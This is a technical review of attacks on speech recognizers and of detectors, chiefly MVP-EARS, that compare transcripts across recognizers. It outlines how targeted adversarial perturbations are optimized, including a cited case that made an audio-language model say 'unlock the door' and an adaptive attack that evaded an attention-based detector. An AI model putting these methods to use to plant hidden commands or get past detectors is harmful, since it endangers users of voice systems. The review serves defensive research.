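# Detecting adversarial audio through recognizer disagreement, model uncertainty and trained classifiers

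## How targeted attacks on speech recognizers work and how a detector is judged

Automatic speech recognizers convert recorded speech into text for voice assistants, dictation programs, captioning services and meeting transcribers. Nearly all of them now use neural networks, and an attacker can exploit a known weakness of these networks by computing a faint noise and adding it to a recording. People notice little or nothing, but the recognizer outputs a different text.

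An adversarial example is a recording made by adding noise, called the perturbation, to an ordinary recording, called the host audio. An untargeted attack succeeds if the recognizer outputs any wrong transcript, while a targeted attack must make it output a specific sentence that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target text. Targeted attacks are harder to build, and they are more dangerous because the target text can be a command. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, gives the example of a home assistant that carries out a bank transaction or unlocks a door while its owner hears ordinary music or speech.

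A detector is a program that runs alongside the recognizer and flags adversarial recordings. The clues it can use depend on how the recognizer converts sound to text.

### From waveform to text

Digital audio is a list of numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a recognizer that takes in 16,000 of these numbers per second. Preprocessing cuts the list into short overlapping frames, usually of about 20 milliseconds, and reduces each frame to a small set of features. In the most common method, described by Abdullah and colleagues, a Fourier transform first gives the strength of each frequency in the frame. A "mel" filter then rescales the result to match human hearing, with more weight on the range from 100 Hz to 8 kHz, where speech lies. A logarithm imitates the way perceived loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity, and a cosine transform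 keeps the few components that carry most of the information. The cosine transform also removes correlations between features, but many newer systems skip it because neural networks handle correlated features well (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*).

For each frame, the network turns the features into a probability distribution over tokens, which in DeepSpeech are the letters, the space and a special blank. The output is a table with one row per frame and one column per token. Taking the most likely token in each row would give something like "llo-ckk" for the word "lock", so a decoder has to turn the table into text.

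Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) is the standard way to train and decode such a network. It solves a practical problem: training data pair a recording with a sentence, but nobody has marked which frame belongs to which letter. CTC therefore counts every possible assignment. A sequence of per-frame tokens "reduces" to a phrase if merging adjacent duplicates and then deleting the blanks (written ε) leaves that phrase. The sequence *a a b ε ε b* reduces to "abb". Over three frames, the phrase "ab" has five such sequences, or alignments: *aab*, *abb*, *εab*, *aεb* and *abε*. The probability of an alignment π is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the probability of a phrase *p* is the sum over all its alignments:

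$$\Pr(p \mid y) = \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(p,y)} \prod_i y^i_{\pi^i}$$

Here *y* is the table of probabilities and $y^i_{\pi^i}$ is the entry for frame *i* and the token that π assigns to it. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of the phrase's probability, so it is small when the network makes the phrase likely. Dynamic programming computes the loss quickly despite the huge number of alignments. At run time, greedy decoding takes the most probable alignment and reduces it to a phrase, while beam search follows many candidate phrases and returns the one with the highest total probability.

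A recognizer of this sort is end-to-end, meaning that one network, trained as a whole, maps audio to text. Other end-to-end designs do without CTC. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, has an encoder that processes the audio and a decoder that generates the text one token at a time, conditioning each token on the audio and the tokens before it. It therefore produces a probability distribution for each position in the text rather than for each audio frame. Other recent systems feed the encoder's output into a large language model.

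Older hybrid recognizers combine three models. An acoustic model estimates which phonetic unit each frame contains. A hidden Markov model, which is a chain of unobserved states with fixed probabilities of moving from one to the next, supplies the order and duration of those units. A separate language model picks the most probable words. Hybrids can also be attacked, and Chen and colleagues point to adversarial examples that fooled Kaldi, a widely used hybrid toolkit.

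### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Training a speech recognizer adjusts the network's weights, with the recordings held fixed, until the right sentence becomes likely. Carlini and Wagner instead held the weights fixed and adjusted the recording until the target text became likely. Their attack is called white-box because it requires access to the model's weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs.

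Write *x* for the host audio, δ for the perturbation and *t* for the target text. Carlini and Wagner measured loudness by comparing peaks in decibels, so that a perturbation at −20 dB has a tenth of the host's peak amplitude and one at −40 dB a hundredth. Ideally the attacker would look for the quietest δ that produces exactly *t*. But a transcript changes in jumps, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. They therefore put the CTC loss in place of the exact condition:

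$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \text{CTC-Loss}(f(x+\delta),\, t) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) \le \tau$$

The constant *c* sets how much weight the target text gets relative to quietness, and τ is the maximum loudness allowed. The search runs as follows.

1. Set τ generously high, so that a solution is easy to find.
2. Pass *x* + δ through the feature extraction and the network, and compute the loss for the target text.
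3. Differentiate that loss all the way back to the individual audio samples, and change every sample of δ a little in the direction that lowers it.
4. Once the recognizer outputs the target text, lower τ and carry on, until the search finds no quieter solution.

Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and chose ten wrong target sentences for each. They counted a success only when the transcript matched the target exactly, and they succeeded every time. The mean perturbation was −31 dB, or about 3% of the original recording's peak, but 95% of the values fell between −15 and −45 dB, and a perturbation at −15 dB is not faint. Each extra character in the target text made the perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Generating one example took roughly an hour on a single graphics card of the time. In all of these tests, the audio files went directly into DeepSpeech,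 without being played through a loudspeaker in a room.

They also found that the CTC loss wastes effort. If the transcript is "ABCX" and the target "ABCD", the loss still rewards making the "A" more certain, although only the "X" needs to change. Their improved version fixes an alignment and penalizes a frame only while some other token beats the wanted one:

$$\ell(y,t) = \max\left(\max_{t' \ne t} y_{t'} - y_t,\; 0\right)$$

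(The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would penalize the attack for succeeding.) This brought the mean down to −38 dB, but the results held only under greedy decoding, and beam search often returned text that was close to the target but not identical. The penalty disappears once the target token scores slightly higher than the others, so an attacker who wants a quiet perturbation has no reason to make the recognizer's output confident, which some detectors exploit.

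Decibels are a crude measure of what people notice. Psychoacoustic attacks exploit the way a loud tone hides weaker tones of nearby frequency. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) describes the usual method, which computes a hearing threshold from the host audio for every frequency at every moment and adds to the loss a penalty on any part of the perturbation above that threshold. The perturbation is not penalized below the threshold, so the optimizer moves the noise to where the host audio masks it. Protopopov also played the resulting audio through a portable speaker into a laptop microphone. The best clip took 11.5 hours to compute and produced the exact target text in four of ten playbacks, though listeners could still hear noise.

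Genetic attacks don't need gradients, so they suit the black-box setting. The attacker starts with a population of randomly perturbed copies of the host audio, scores each by how close the recognizer's output comes to the target text, recombines the best copies, adds random mutations and repeats. Scoring each copy requires a query to the recognizer, so these attacks need many queries, and long target texts are hard to reach.

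### Whether the attacks still work

Recognizers have changed a lot since DeepSpeech. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 of them in a tally dated 27 March 2026. It ranked them by accuracy and speed, so it is only a rough guide to which ones people use. Among the open models, 28 had a Conformer encoder (a network that mixes convolution with attention), 25 had an encoder from the Whisper family, and 15 had an encoder with self-supervised pretraining, meaning it trained on unlabeled audio before it learned to transcribe. The best known of this last group is wav2vec 2.0. CTC was still common. It was used in 26 models, compared with 32 that used a transformer decoder and 12 that used a large language model. The tally has no category for hidden Markov hybrids.

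Targeted attacks with access to the weights still succeed on the newer designs that researchers have tried, though less consistently than on DeepSpeech. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) found that the plain Carlini and Wagner attack struggled against Whisper because the first token of the transcript was hard to change. When they gave that token extra weight in the loss, the attack worked on between 53% and 100% of recordings, depending on the model. They tested only 17 recordings, so each one changes the success rate by about six points. The added noise was also louder on the biggest models. The signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the perturbation is fainter relative to the original audio, averaged 26.6 dB on Whisper large, below the 30 dB that Olivier and Raj required for a success.

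More recent work attacks models that pass audio to a language model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) computed a single reusable perturbation for each target phrase and added it to thousands of recordings. Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from Alibaba, then output "unlock the door" word for word in 92.6% of cases, averaged over three datasets. The rate for the wake phrase "Hey Qwen" was 72.8%. Random noise of the same amplitude never worked. The attack needed gradients only from the model's encoder, which is the publicly downloadable Whisper encoder.

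Liu, Innuganti and Yan (2026), in *GhostPrefix*, report an average success rate of 93.4% in making 13 open recognizers output a chosen transcript. Their attack plays a clip of about one second before the speech. The clip resembles a notification tone or a car horn, so the result is weak evidence about attacks that use faint added noise. When a commercial service keeps its weights private, an attacker must use black-box methods or build an example on an open model and hope it also works on the service.

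### Three families of detector

Each family of detector relies on a different assumption about attacked audio. Disagreement detectors compare the transcript from the target recognizer, the one whose output the user acts on, with those from one or more auxiliary recognizers. They rely on perturbations not transferring, meaning that a perturbation fitted to one recognizer does not fool another. Abdullah and colleagues found almost no transfer, Chen and colleagues achieved it, and *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) found it among self-supervised CTC recognizers but not from them to Whisper. Uncertainty detectors need only one recognizer. They rely on it scoring the attacker's text only slightly above the alternatives, which should produce unstable transcripts or high predictive entropy, where probability is spread over many tokens. Trained classifiers are separate networks that learn from labeled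 examples to detect the regular traces that perturbations are assumed to leave in the audio or in the recognizer's internal signals.

### Error rates and rare attacks

Most detectors output a suspicion score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a recording counts as an attack. The false positive rate is the share of clean recordings the detector flags, and the false negative rate is the share of attacks it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

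Researchers often report the AUROC to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots the rate of attacks caught against the rate of false alarms. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random attack higher than a random clean recording, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 99% of clean recordings score below every attack and the other 1% score above every attack. The AUROC is 0.99, but any threshold that catches even one attack also flags at least 1% of clean recordings.

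Whether a 1% false positive rate is tolerable depends on how rare attacks are. Many tests use equal numbers of attacked and clean recordings, but attacks are much rarer in ordinary traffic. If a service receives a million recordings and 100 of them are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false positive rate will flag about 99 attacks and about 10,000 clean recordings.

| | Half-and-half test | Service traffic |
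|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Clean recordings | 100 | 999,900 |
| True alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 99% | about 1% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but the share of alarms that are real falls by a factor of a hundred. A program that never flags anything would be 99.99% accurate on the service's traffic. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in ten thousand for even half of the alarms to be real. Small tests cannot establish a rate that low. Zero false alarms on 100 clean recordings is compatible with a true rate of 3%, and supporting a rate of one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean recordings without a false alarm. Clean speech is easy to obtain, so there is little reason to use a small clean test set.

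### Fixed and adaptive attacks

All these numbers also depend on what the attacker knew. In a fixed-attack test, researchers generate adversarial examples against the recognizer alone and check how many the detector flags. This is a fair model of an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defense and designs around it, for instance by optimizing one perturbation to fool both the recognizer and the detector (a joint attack).

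*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector that inspects how an audio-language model distributes its attention. When the attacker weakened the attack's effect on attention, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, and the attack's success score dropped by no more than 0.10. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier detectors for speech recognizers and judged all of them vulnerable to attackers with full knowledge of the defense. They aim only to force such an attacker to add so much noise that people can hear it. An adaptive test should therefore report how loud the perturbation had to become as well as how often the attack succeeded.

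## MVP-EARS: comparing the transcripts of several recognizers

The MVP-EARS detector runs several recognizers on the same recording and flags it if their transcripts differ too much. Zeng, Su and colleagues built it around DeepSpeech in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). The numbers below come from the longer 2019 conference version of that workshop paper.

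### Independent versions of one program

MVP stands for multiversion programming, a method from 1977 for making computer systems more reliable. Programmers independently write several versions of a program from one specification. The versions run side by side, and the system compares their results at set checkpoints. Independent programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake, so a mismatch points to a bug in one of the versions. Flight control software on airliners works this way. The method also helps against attackers, because an exploit for a flaw in one version will usually fail on the others.

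Zeng and colleagues treated speech recognizers as versions of one program. The recognizers do the same job, but different companies developed them with different architectures and training data. They should transcribe ordinary speech almost identically. An adversarial example corresponds to a software exploit. If it fools only the recognizer it was built for, the others will still output roughly what the speaker said.

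Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018) had already built a similar detector for images in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*. They passed each image through two classifiers with different architectures and gave both sets of class probabilities to a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for drawing a boundary between two classes, which classified the image as attacked or clean. They tested the detector on handwritten digits and small color photographs, with about equal numbers of attacked and clean images. Its accuracy was between 91% and 93% on the four gradient-based attacks tested, and they report similar results on attack methods absent from the training data.

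Zeng and colleagues saw a weakness in comparing probabilities, because an attacker can adjust an image gradually until the two classifiers give similar ones. MVP-EARS compares only the finished transcripts, so the attacker has to make the recognizers output similar text. This gives limited protection, because an attacker can use the CTC loss, as Carlini and Wagner did, and add together the losses of two recognizers. MVP-EARS's protection comes from the difficulty of finding one perturbation that fools several recognizers.

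### From recording to verdict

The detector works in four steps.

1. The target recognizer and every auxiliary recognizer transcribe the recording in parallel.
2. A phonetic algorithm replaces the words of each transcript with codes for their pronunciation.
3. A similarity measure compares the target recognizer's coded transcript with that of each auxiliary. This gives one score between 0 and 1 per auxiliary, where 1 means the most similar.
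4. A classifier takes these scores and labels the recording as clean or adversarial.

The target recognizer was DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The auxiliaries were DeepSpeech 0.1.1, which has the same architecture with some improvements in the implementation, and two commercial services, Google Cloud Speech and Amazon Transcribe. Zeng and colleagues show what happened with one adversarial example, in which the speaker says "I wish you wouldn't" and the target text is "a sight for sore eyes":

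| Transcript | Recognizers that output it |
|---|---|
| A sight for sore eyes | DeepSpeech 0.1.0 (target) |
| I wish you live | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 |
| I wish you wouldn't. | Google and Amazon |

The perturbation had no visible effect on the two commercial services. It changed DeepSpeech 0.1.1's transcript, but the result was far from the target text.

Phonetic encoding is meant to prevent false alarms by removing differences in how two recognizers spell the same sounds. In the slides for their conference talk, Zeng and colleagues (2019) give the example of "pear" and "pair", which get a similarity of 1, but they don't name the encoding algorithm they used. Soundex, the best-known phonetic algorithm, keeps the first letter of a word, drops the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits according to their sound, so both "pear" and "pair" become P600.

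The similarity measure is Jaro-Winkler, which statisticians developed to match names across census files despite typing errors. Yancey (2005), in *Evaluating String Comparator Performance for Record Linkage*, gives the basic formula for two strings of lengths *m* and *n*:

$$J = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{c}{m} + \frac{c}{n} + \frac{c-t}{c}\right)$$

Here *c* is the number of characters the strings have in common. Two identical characters count as common only if their positions differ by less than half the length of the longer string, rounded down. The number of transpositions, *t*, is half the number of common characters that are out of order, also rounded down. If the strings have no characters in common, the score is 0.

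Take MARTHA and MARHTA. Both have six letters, so matching letters may be at most two positions apart. All six letters find a partner, which gives *c* = 6. The T and the H have swapped places, so two common characters are out of order and *t* = 1. The score is

$$J = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{6}{6} + \frac{6}{6} + \frac{5}{6}\right) = 0.944$$

Winkler's addition is a bonus for strings that begin the same way. If *p* is the number of identical characters at the start, up to a maximum of four, the final score is

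$$J_W = J + \frac{p\,(1-J)}{10}$$

MARTHA and MARHTA share the prefix MAR, so *p* = 3 and the score rises to 0.944 + 0.3 × 0.056 = 0.961. Porter and Winkler list the same two values in *Approximate String Comparison and its Effect on an Advanced Record Linkage System*. They justify the bonus with a large study of typing errors, which found the fewest errors at the beginning of a string. There is no obvious reason why the errors of speech recognizers should follow the same pattern.

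Zeng and colleagues chose the measure by comparing Jaro-Winkler with cosine similarity and the Jaccard index (the overlap between two sets), testing each with and without phonetic encoding. Jaro-Winkler with encoding performed best, though mostly by a handful of recordings out of 960. In one setup, encoding cut the Jaccard index's false alarms from 38 to 3 out of 480 clean recordings. It changed the Jaro-Winkler results by two recordings at most, probably because Jaro-Winkler already gives similar spellings a high score. For example, "pear" and "pair" score 0.85 without any encoding.

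Even unrelated English sentences have Jaro-Winkler scores well above 0 because they share many letters, so the score can't be read as a percentage of agreement. Compared as plain letters, "a sight for sore eyes" and "I wish you wouldn't" score about 0.57. The detector therefore has to learn the boundary between clean and attacked recordings. With a single auxiliary recognizer, each recording has only one score and the classifier does little more than set a threshold, but with three it can weigh three scores against each other. Zeng and colleagues tried three kinds of classifier, and an SVM did slightly better overall than the other two.

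### Results on existing attacks

The test set had 2,400 clean recordings and 2,400 adversarial examples. The clean recordings came from the clearer-speech part of LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading books aloud. The adversarial examples all fooled DeepSpeech 0.1.0, and 1,800 of them were white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner supplied 990 of these, and Zeng and colleagues made the other 810 by embedding the same target sentences in LibriSpeech recordings. The remaining 600 adversarial examples were black-box attacks made with a genetic algorithm combined with gradient estimation, which could embed only two words per recording.

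Zeng and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which means they split the data into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. These are the averages with the SVM:

| Auxiliary recognizers | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1 | 99.56% | 0.38% | 0.50% |
| Google | 98.92% | 1.71% | 0.46% |
| Amazon | 99.71% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
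| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Google | 99.75% | 0.29% | 0.21% |
| DeepSpeech 0.1.1, Amazon | 99.86% | 0.08% | 0.21% |
| Google, Amazon | 99.82% | 0.08% | 0.29% |
| All three | 99.88% | 0.04% | 0.21% |

Adding auxiliaries reduced false alarms, even though each one is another chance for a disagreement. The classifier uses all the scores together, so one auxiliary's mistake on a clean recording need not trigger an alarm when the others agree with the target recognizer.

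The result for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 is surprising because that version is nearly the same recognizer as the target. Zeng and colleagues conclude that users needn't worry much about how different the auxiliary is. It is safer to conclude only that these particular attacks fit one set of weights so tightly that even a small update breaks them. The attacks were designed to fool only one recognizer, and when Zeng and colleagues tried to build examples that fool two, they failed.

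The accuracy of the auxiliary recognizer matters far more. When Zeng and colleagues used Kaldi as the auxiliary, which made many mistakes on clean speech in their setup, the detector's accuracy fell below 80% on a test where guessing gets 50%. An inaccurate auxiliary often disagrees with the target recognizer even on clean speech, so disagreement is no longer a sign of attack.

The false positive rate of 0.04% corresponds to one false alarm in 2,400 clean recordings, and a single error in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2%. For the service with a million recordings and 100 attacks, 0.04% would mean 400 false alarms, so about one alarm in five would be real. At 0.2% there would be 2,000 false alarms. This is still much better than the 1% detector in the earlier example, and an operator might accept it if a false alarm only means asking the user to repeat the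 command.

The clean recordings were also easy to transcribe. People reading a book into a microphone speak more clearly than people talking to a phone in the kitchen, and recognizers agree more on clear speech. Some of the attacks, however, were Carlini and Wagner's, which used Common Voice recordings that volunteers make on their own equipment. Some of the disagreement on those attacks may come from the recordings themselves. A fairer test would include clean Common Voice recordings too.

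### New attack methods and plain noise

A detector trained on one kind of attack may miss others. In the first of two tests of this, Zeng and colleagues trained the detector without attacks and set a threshold on the similarity score so that fewer than 5% of clean recordings fell below it. The thresholds were 0.88 for DeepSpeech 0.1.1, 0.82 for Google and 0.85 for Amazon. With a single auxiliary recognizer, the detector caught between 99.83% and 100% of the 2,400 attacks.

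The systems with several auxiliaries also detected at least 99.17% of black-box attacks after being trained only on white-box attacks, and the rate was at least 99.89% when the training and test sets were swapped. Comparing transcripts has the advantage of working across attack types because the scores depend only on the texts, and every successful targeted attack has to change the text, however the perturbation was produced. But all these tests used fixed attacks against the same version of DeepSpeech, and none of the attacks was designed to affect the auxiliaries.

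The noise test is harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues took 118 Common Voice recordings of speakers with US accents and added noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of −6 dB, so the noise was about four times as powerful as the speech. People could still understand the words, but the recognizers' word error rate rose above 80%. The detector flagged more than 90% of these recordings at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones.

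Zeng and colleagues count this as a success against untargeted attacks, but the noise was not computed to fool a recognizer and is loud enough for anyone to hear. The recordings could equally represent a person giving a command next to a running vacuum cleaner, in which case the detector raised a false alarm on more than 90% of them. Rejecting recordings that the recognizer can't understand may still be useful, but an operator who wants to know about attacks would get many false alarms from household noise.

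### Simulated attacks that fool several recognizers

MVP-EARS depends on attacks not transferring between recognizers, and Zeng and colleagues expected attackers would eventually find ways to make them transfer. They had no such attacks to train on, so they made up the similarity scores such attacks would produce. Each of these hypothetical adversarial examples is a list of three scores, one for each auxiliary recognizer, with no corresponding audio.

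If an attack fools both the target recognizer and Google, both output the target text, so their transcripts agree as well as they would on a clean recording of that text. For each auxiliary that an imagined attack fools, Zeng and colleagues therefore drew a random score from the 2,400 clean recordings. For each auxiliary it doesn't fool, they drew a score from the real attacks. They made 2,400 lists of scores for each of six cases: three in which the attack fools one auxiliary and three in which it fools two. They left out attacks that fool all three, because every score would then come from the clean recordings and no classifier could tell the difference.

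When they trained and tested the classifier on the same case, its accuracy was between 96.46% and 99.25%. Results varied much more when the cases differed:

| Auxiliaries fooled in training | Auxiliaries fooled in the test | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| None (the real attacks) | Any one | 99.83% |
| None (the real attacks) | Any two | 30.33% to 65.17% |
| Google | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Amazon | 16.04% |
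| Google and Amazon | DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google | 10.08% |

The last row shows why the detector can fail badly. When an attack fools Google and Amazon, only the score for DeepSpeech 0.1.1 is low, and a classifier trained on such attacks will rely on that score. Attacks that fool DeepSpeech 0.1.1 and Google make that score high and leave only Amazon's low, so the classifier mostly labels them as clean.

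The remedy was to train one combined system on all three cases in which an attack fools two auxiliaries. Its accuracy was 97.22%, with a false positive rate of 3.47% and a false negative rate of 2.08%. It also caught all of the real attacks and all of the made-up ones that fool a single auxiliary. (Zeng and colleagues used 7,200 clean score lists here, three times the number of their clean recordings, and do not explain where the extra ones came from. If they repeated lists, the same ones may have appeared in both training and testing.)

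The combined system has to raise an alarm when even one auxiliary disagrees, so its false positive rate is more than 80 times that of the system trained on real attacks. The service with a million recordings would get about 35,000 false alarms instead of 400. Its operator would have to decide whether protection against attacks that nobody has built yet is worth that many interruptions.

The simulation tests only the classifier, the last of the four steps, so it cannot show whether attacks that fool two auxiliaries are possible or how often they would succeed. It does show that a classifier trained on ordinary attacks can miss such attacks, and that different training can fix this, though with a tradeoff. The made-up scores may also be too easy to classify. Zeng and colleagues drew the low scores from attacks that did not target the auxiliaries. A real attack strong enough to fool two auxiliaries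 would probably push the third one's transcript toward the target text too, raising its score above the simulated one. Zeng and colleagues also drew each score separately, whereas in real recordings the scores rise and fall together, because mumbled speech is hard for every recognizer.

### Where comparing transcripts goes wrong

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector will probably fail if the target text resembles the host text. They see this as a gain, since the attacker can no longer hide a command in an arbitrary recording. But a small change in wording can reverse the meaning of a command. On plain letters, "turn the heating on" and "turn the heating off" get a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.97, far above the thresholds of 0.82 to 0.88, so an attack that swaps one for the other would look like a minor difference in spelling. The bonus for shared prefixes makes this slightly worse,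 because many commands begin with the same verb. Giving more weight to words such as "off", "not" or the amount of a payment would catch more of these attacks, but it would also flag more ordinary recognition errors.

Ordinary speech can cause disagreement too. The experiment with Kaldi suggests that if one recognizer handles a speaker's accent badly, that speaker's recordings would get low similarity scores and the detector would flag them more often than other people's. Zeng and colleagues did not measure this. Nearly all of their clean speech came from a single collection, and the noise test used only US accents. The average false positive rate could look acceptable even if some users had their commands rejected every day.

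Running a second recognizer alongside the first can add little delay. DeepSpeech 0.1.0 took 8.8 seconds on average to transcribe a recording, and running version 0.1.1 at the same time added 0.065 seconds. Comparing the transcripts and classifying the scores took a few millionths of a second. The amount of computation still roughly doubles with one auxiliary recognizer of similar size and quadruples with three, and since attacks are rare, nearly all of the extra computation goes into checking clean speech. Amazon's service caused long delays, and Zeng and colleagues suggest running good recognizers locally instead. That would also avoid sending every recording to another company.

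### Later detectors and newer recognizers

Several later detectors compare transcripts without needing a second recognizer. *WaveGuard* (2021) passes the original recording and an altered copy through the same recognizer and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ. One way to alter the copy is to reduce the audio to a mel spectrogram, which keeps mainly the information that matters for hearing, and then turn the spectrogram back into sound. This is meant to remove the perturbation while preserving the speech.

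*Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising* (Park, Ji and Kim, 2021) adds noise to the logits rather than the audio. Logits are the raw scores that a recognizer gives to each token before the decoder turns them into text. The method compares the resulting transcript with the one the recognizer outputs without the noise, and it needs no additional training. Like *WaveGuard*, it relies on attacked transcripts being fragile within one recognizer. It is therefore especially vulnerable to attacks that make the target text more stable, but not to attacks that transfer to other recognizers.

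MVP-EARS remains the standard example of comparing different recognizers. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 500 papers relevant to robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Of the defenses it lists for speech recognizers, only MVP-EARS checks one model's output against that of others. The published results for MVP-EARS still cover only DeepSpeech and the commercial services of 2018 and 2019, so its performance with current recognizers must largely be inferred.

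Whisper would in some respects be a better auxiliary than any Zeng and colleagues had. An accurate auxiliary causes fewer disagreements on clean speech, and *Hearing the Unspoken* found that attacks built on self-supervised CTC recognizers did not transfer to Whisper. Comparing transcripts should also catch some attacks on Whisper itself. *Muting Whisper* (2024) describes a 0.64-second sound that makes Whisper output no text when played before any speech. The sound works only on Whisper, so an auxiliary of another kind should still transcribe the speech. The similarity between that transcript and Whisper's empty one would be 0, because they have no characters in common.

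However, Whisper sometimes invents sentences when nobody is speaking, which could cause false alarms. If the target recognizer correctly outputs nothing for a slammed door while Whisper outputs a sentence, the detector will flag the sound as an attack. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the large-v3 version invented sentences on 86.88% of their recordings without speech. They reduced the rate to 27.33% by adjusting Whisper's internal signals while it ran. An operator could also use a simple filter to run the detector only on recordings that contain speech.

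Choosing independent auxiliaries has also become harder. Multiversion programming works because the versions have separate origins, but many current recognizers share parts, such as the Whisper encoder through which Ziv and colleagues attacked Qwen2-Audio. Two products from different companies can therefore have the same weak point. An operator who wants independent transcripts has to check each recognizer's encoder and training data, but this information is often unavailable for closed commercial services.

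## Early tests of whether an attack on one recognizer fools another

A detector that compares transcripts can catch an attack as long as the auxiliary recognizer doesn't output the target text, even if it gets some of the speaker's words wrong. In the MVP-EARS example, DeepSpeech 0.1.1 made such errors, but its transcript was still far from the target text. To get past the detector, an attack has to transfer as a targeted attack, with both recognizers outputting the target text or something very close to it.

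In 2018, Carlini and Wagner left open the question of transfer, or whether a single perturbation could make several recognizers output the same text, as often happens with image classifiers. An attacker could attempt this by building an example on one recognizer and hoping it works on another, or by using both recognizers to build it. In early tests, researchers tried both methods, and most attempts failed.

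### Attacking two recognizers in turn

In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan, Chen and colleagues hid commands in songs so that the Kaldi recognizer would output them. DeepSpeech output none of the commands when given several of these songs. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on ten of the songs, using each song's hidden command as the target text, until DeepSpeech output it too. They report that Kaldi still recognized the commands afterwards.

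Zeng and colleagues could not reproduce Yuan and colleagues' result. They followed the same procedure, using an adversarial example for Kaldi as the host audio for an attack on DeepSpeech 0.1.0. The results fooled DeepSpeech but no longer fooled Kaldi. They also attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.0 with Carlini and Wagner's method and then version 0.1.1 with the genetic method, and none of the results fooled both versions. When they changed just the Kaldi setting that controls how many audio frames each output covers, the CommanderSong examples stopped working. They give no counts for these tests and don't explain why Yuan and colleagues got a different result.

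Attacking two recognizers one after the other is a weak way to fool both. The second attack's loss function includes only the second recognizer, so the optimization can undo the changes that fooled the first. The failures show that the first perturbation is fragile, but they don't rule out a perturbation that fools both recognizers. A stronger test would optimize against both at once.

### Nine copies of DeepSpeech

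Abdullah and colleagues ran a much larger test for their 2020 survey. They trained nine DeepSpeech models on LibriSpeech, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Each model had a word error rate of about 8%.

The researchers selected 98 recordings that all nine models transcribed correctly. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 1,000 steps on each recording, with 11 target texts such as "open the door" and "transfer money to my account". They saved faint examples, where the attacked model had low confidence in the target text, and louder ones, where it had high confidence. This gave 17,243 adversarial examples, which they passed to the other models. None of the examples transferred, and the target text was not even among the other models' ten most likely transcripts.

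Abdullah and colleagues then trained nine more models with the same seed as well, so that an attacker would know everything about the training. Again, no attacks transferred. They attribute this to the graphics cards used for training, which do many calculations in parallel and not always in the same order. The varying order causes tiny rounding differences, which can grow over a long training run until two supposedly identical models respond differently to the same perturbation.

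Many of the examples are snapshots from the same attack run, so the test was smaller than the number of examples suggests. It covered only 1,078 combinations of recording and target text. If these count as independent trials, zero successes is compatible with a true transfer rate of up to about 0.3%, which is still very low even though the conditions favored the attacker.

To check whether the attack method was the problem, Abdullah and colleagues switched to projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient but caps the change to each audio sample, in this case at 5%. They kept only examples in which the attacked model's confidence was above 0.9. They report that none of roughly 240,000 examples transferred. (The rows of their table add up to about 304,000, because the printed total leaves out "open the door".)

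Attacks did transfer when the researchers made the task much easier by targeting the model's own second or third most likely transcript instead of a command. They give "Mary belittled a lamb" as an example of a second choice for "Mary had a little lamb".

| Target text | Faint examples that transferred | Louder examples that transferred | Target text among the ten most likely transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
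| Second most likely transcript | 6.5% | 40% | 68% |
| Third most likely transcript | 3.0% | 31% | 63% |

These successes matter little for a detector, which would probably miss such attacks anyway because the target text is so close to what the speaker said. But they show that transfer depends on how much the target transcript differs from the correct one and how strong the perturbation is. Most of the faint examples failed to transfer even when the target was the transcript closest to the correct one.

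### Which parts of a recognizer prevent transfer

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), tried to find out why the attacks failed to transfer. They began by removing or changing parts of DeepSpeech one at a time, but the transfer rate stayed at 0%. To see any effect, they needed a recognizer simple enough for some attacks to transfer.

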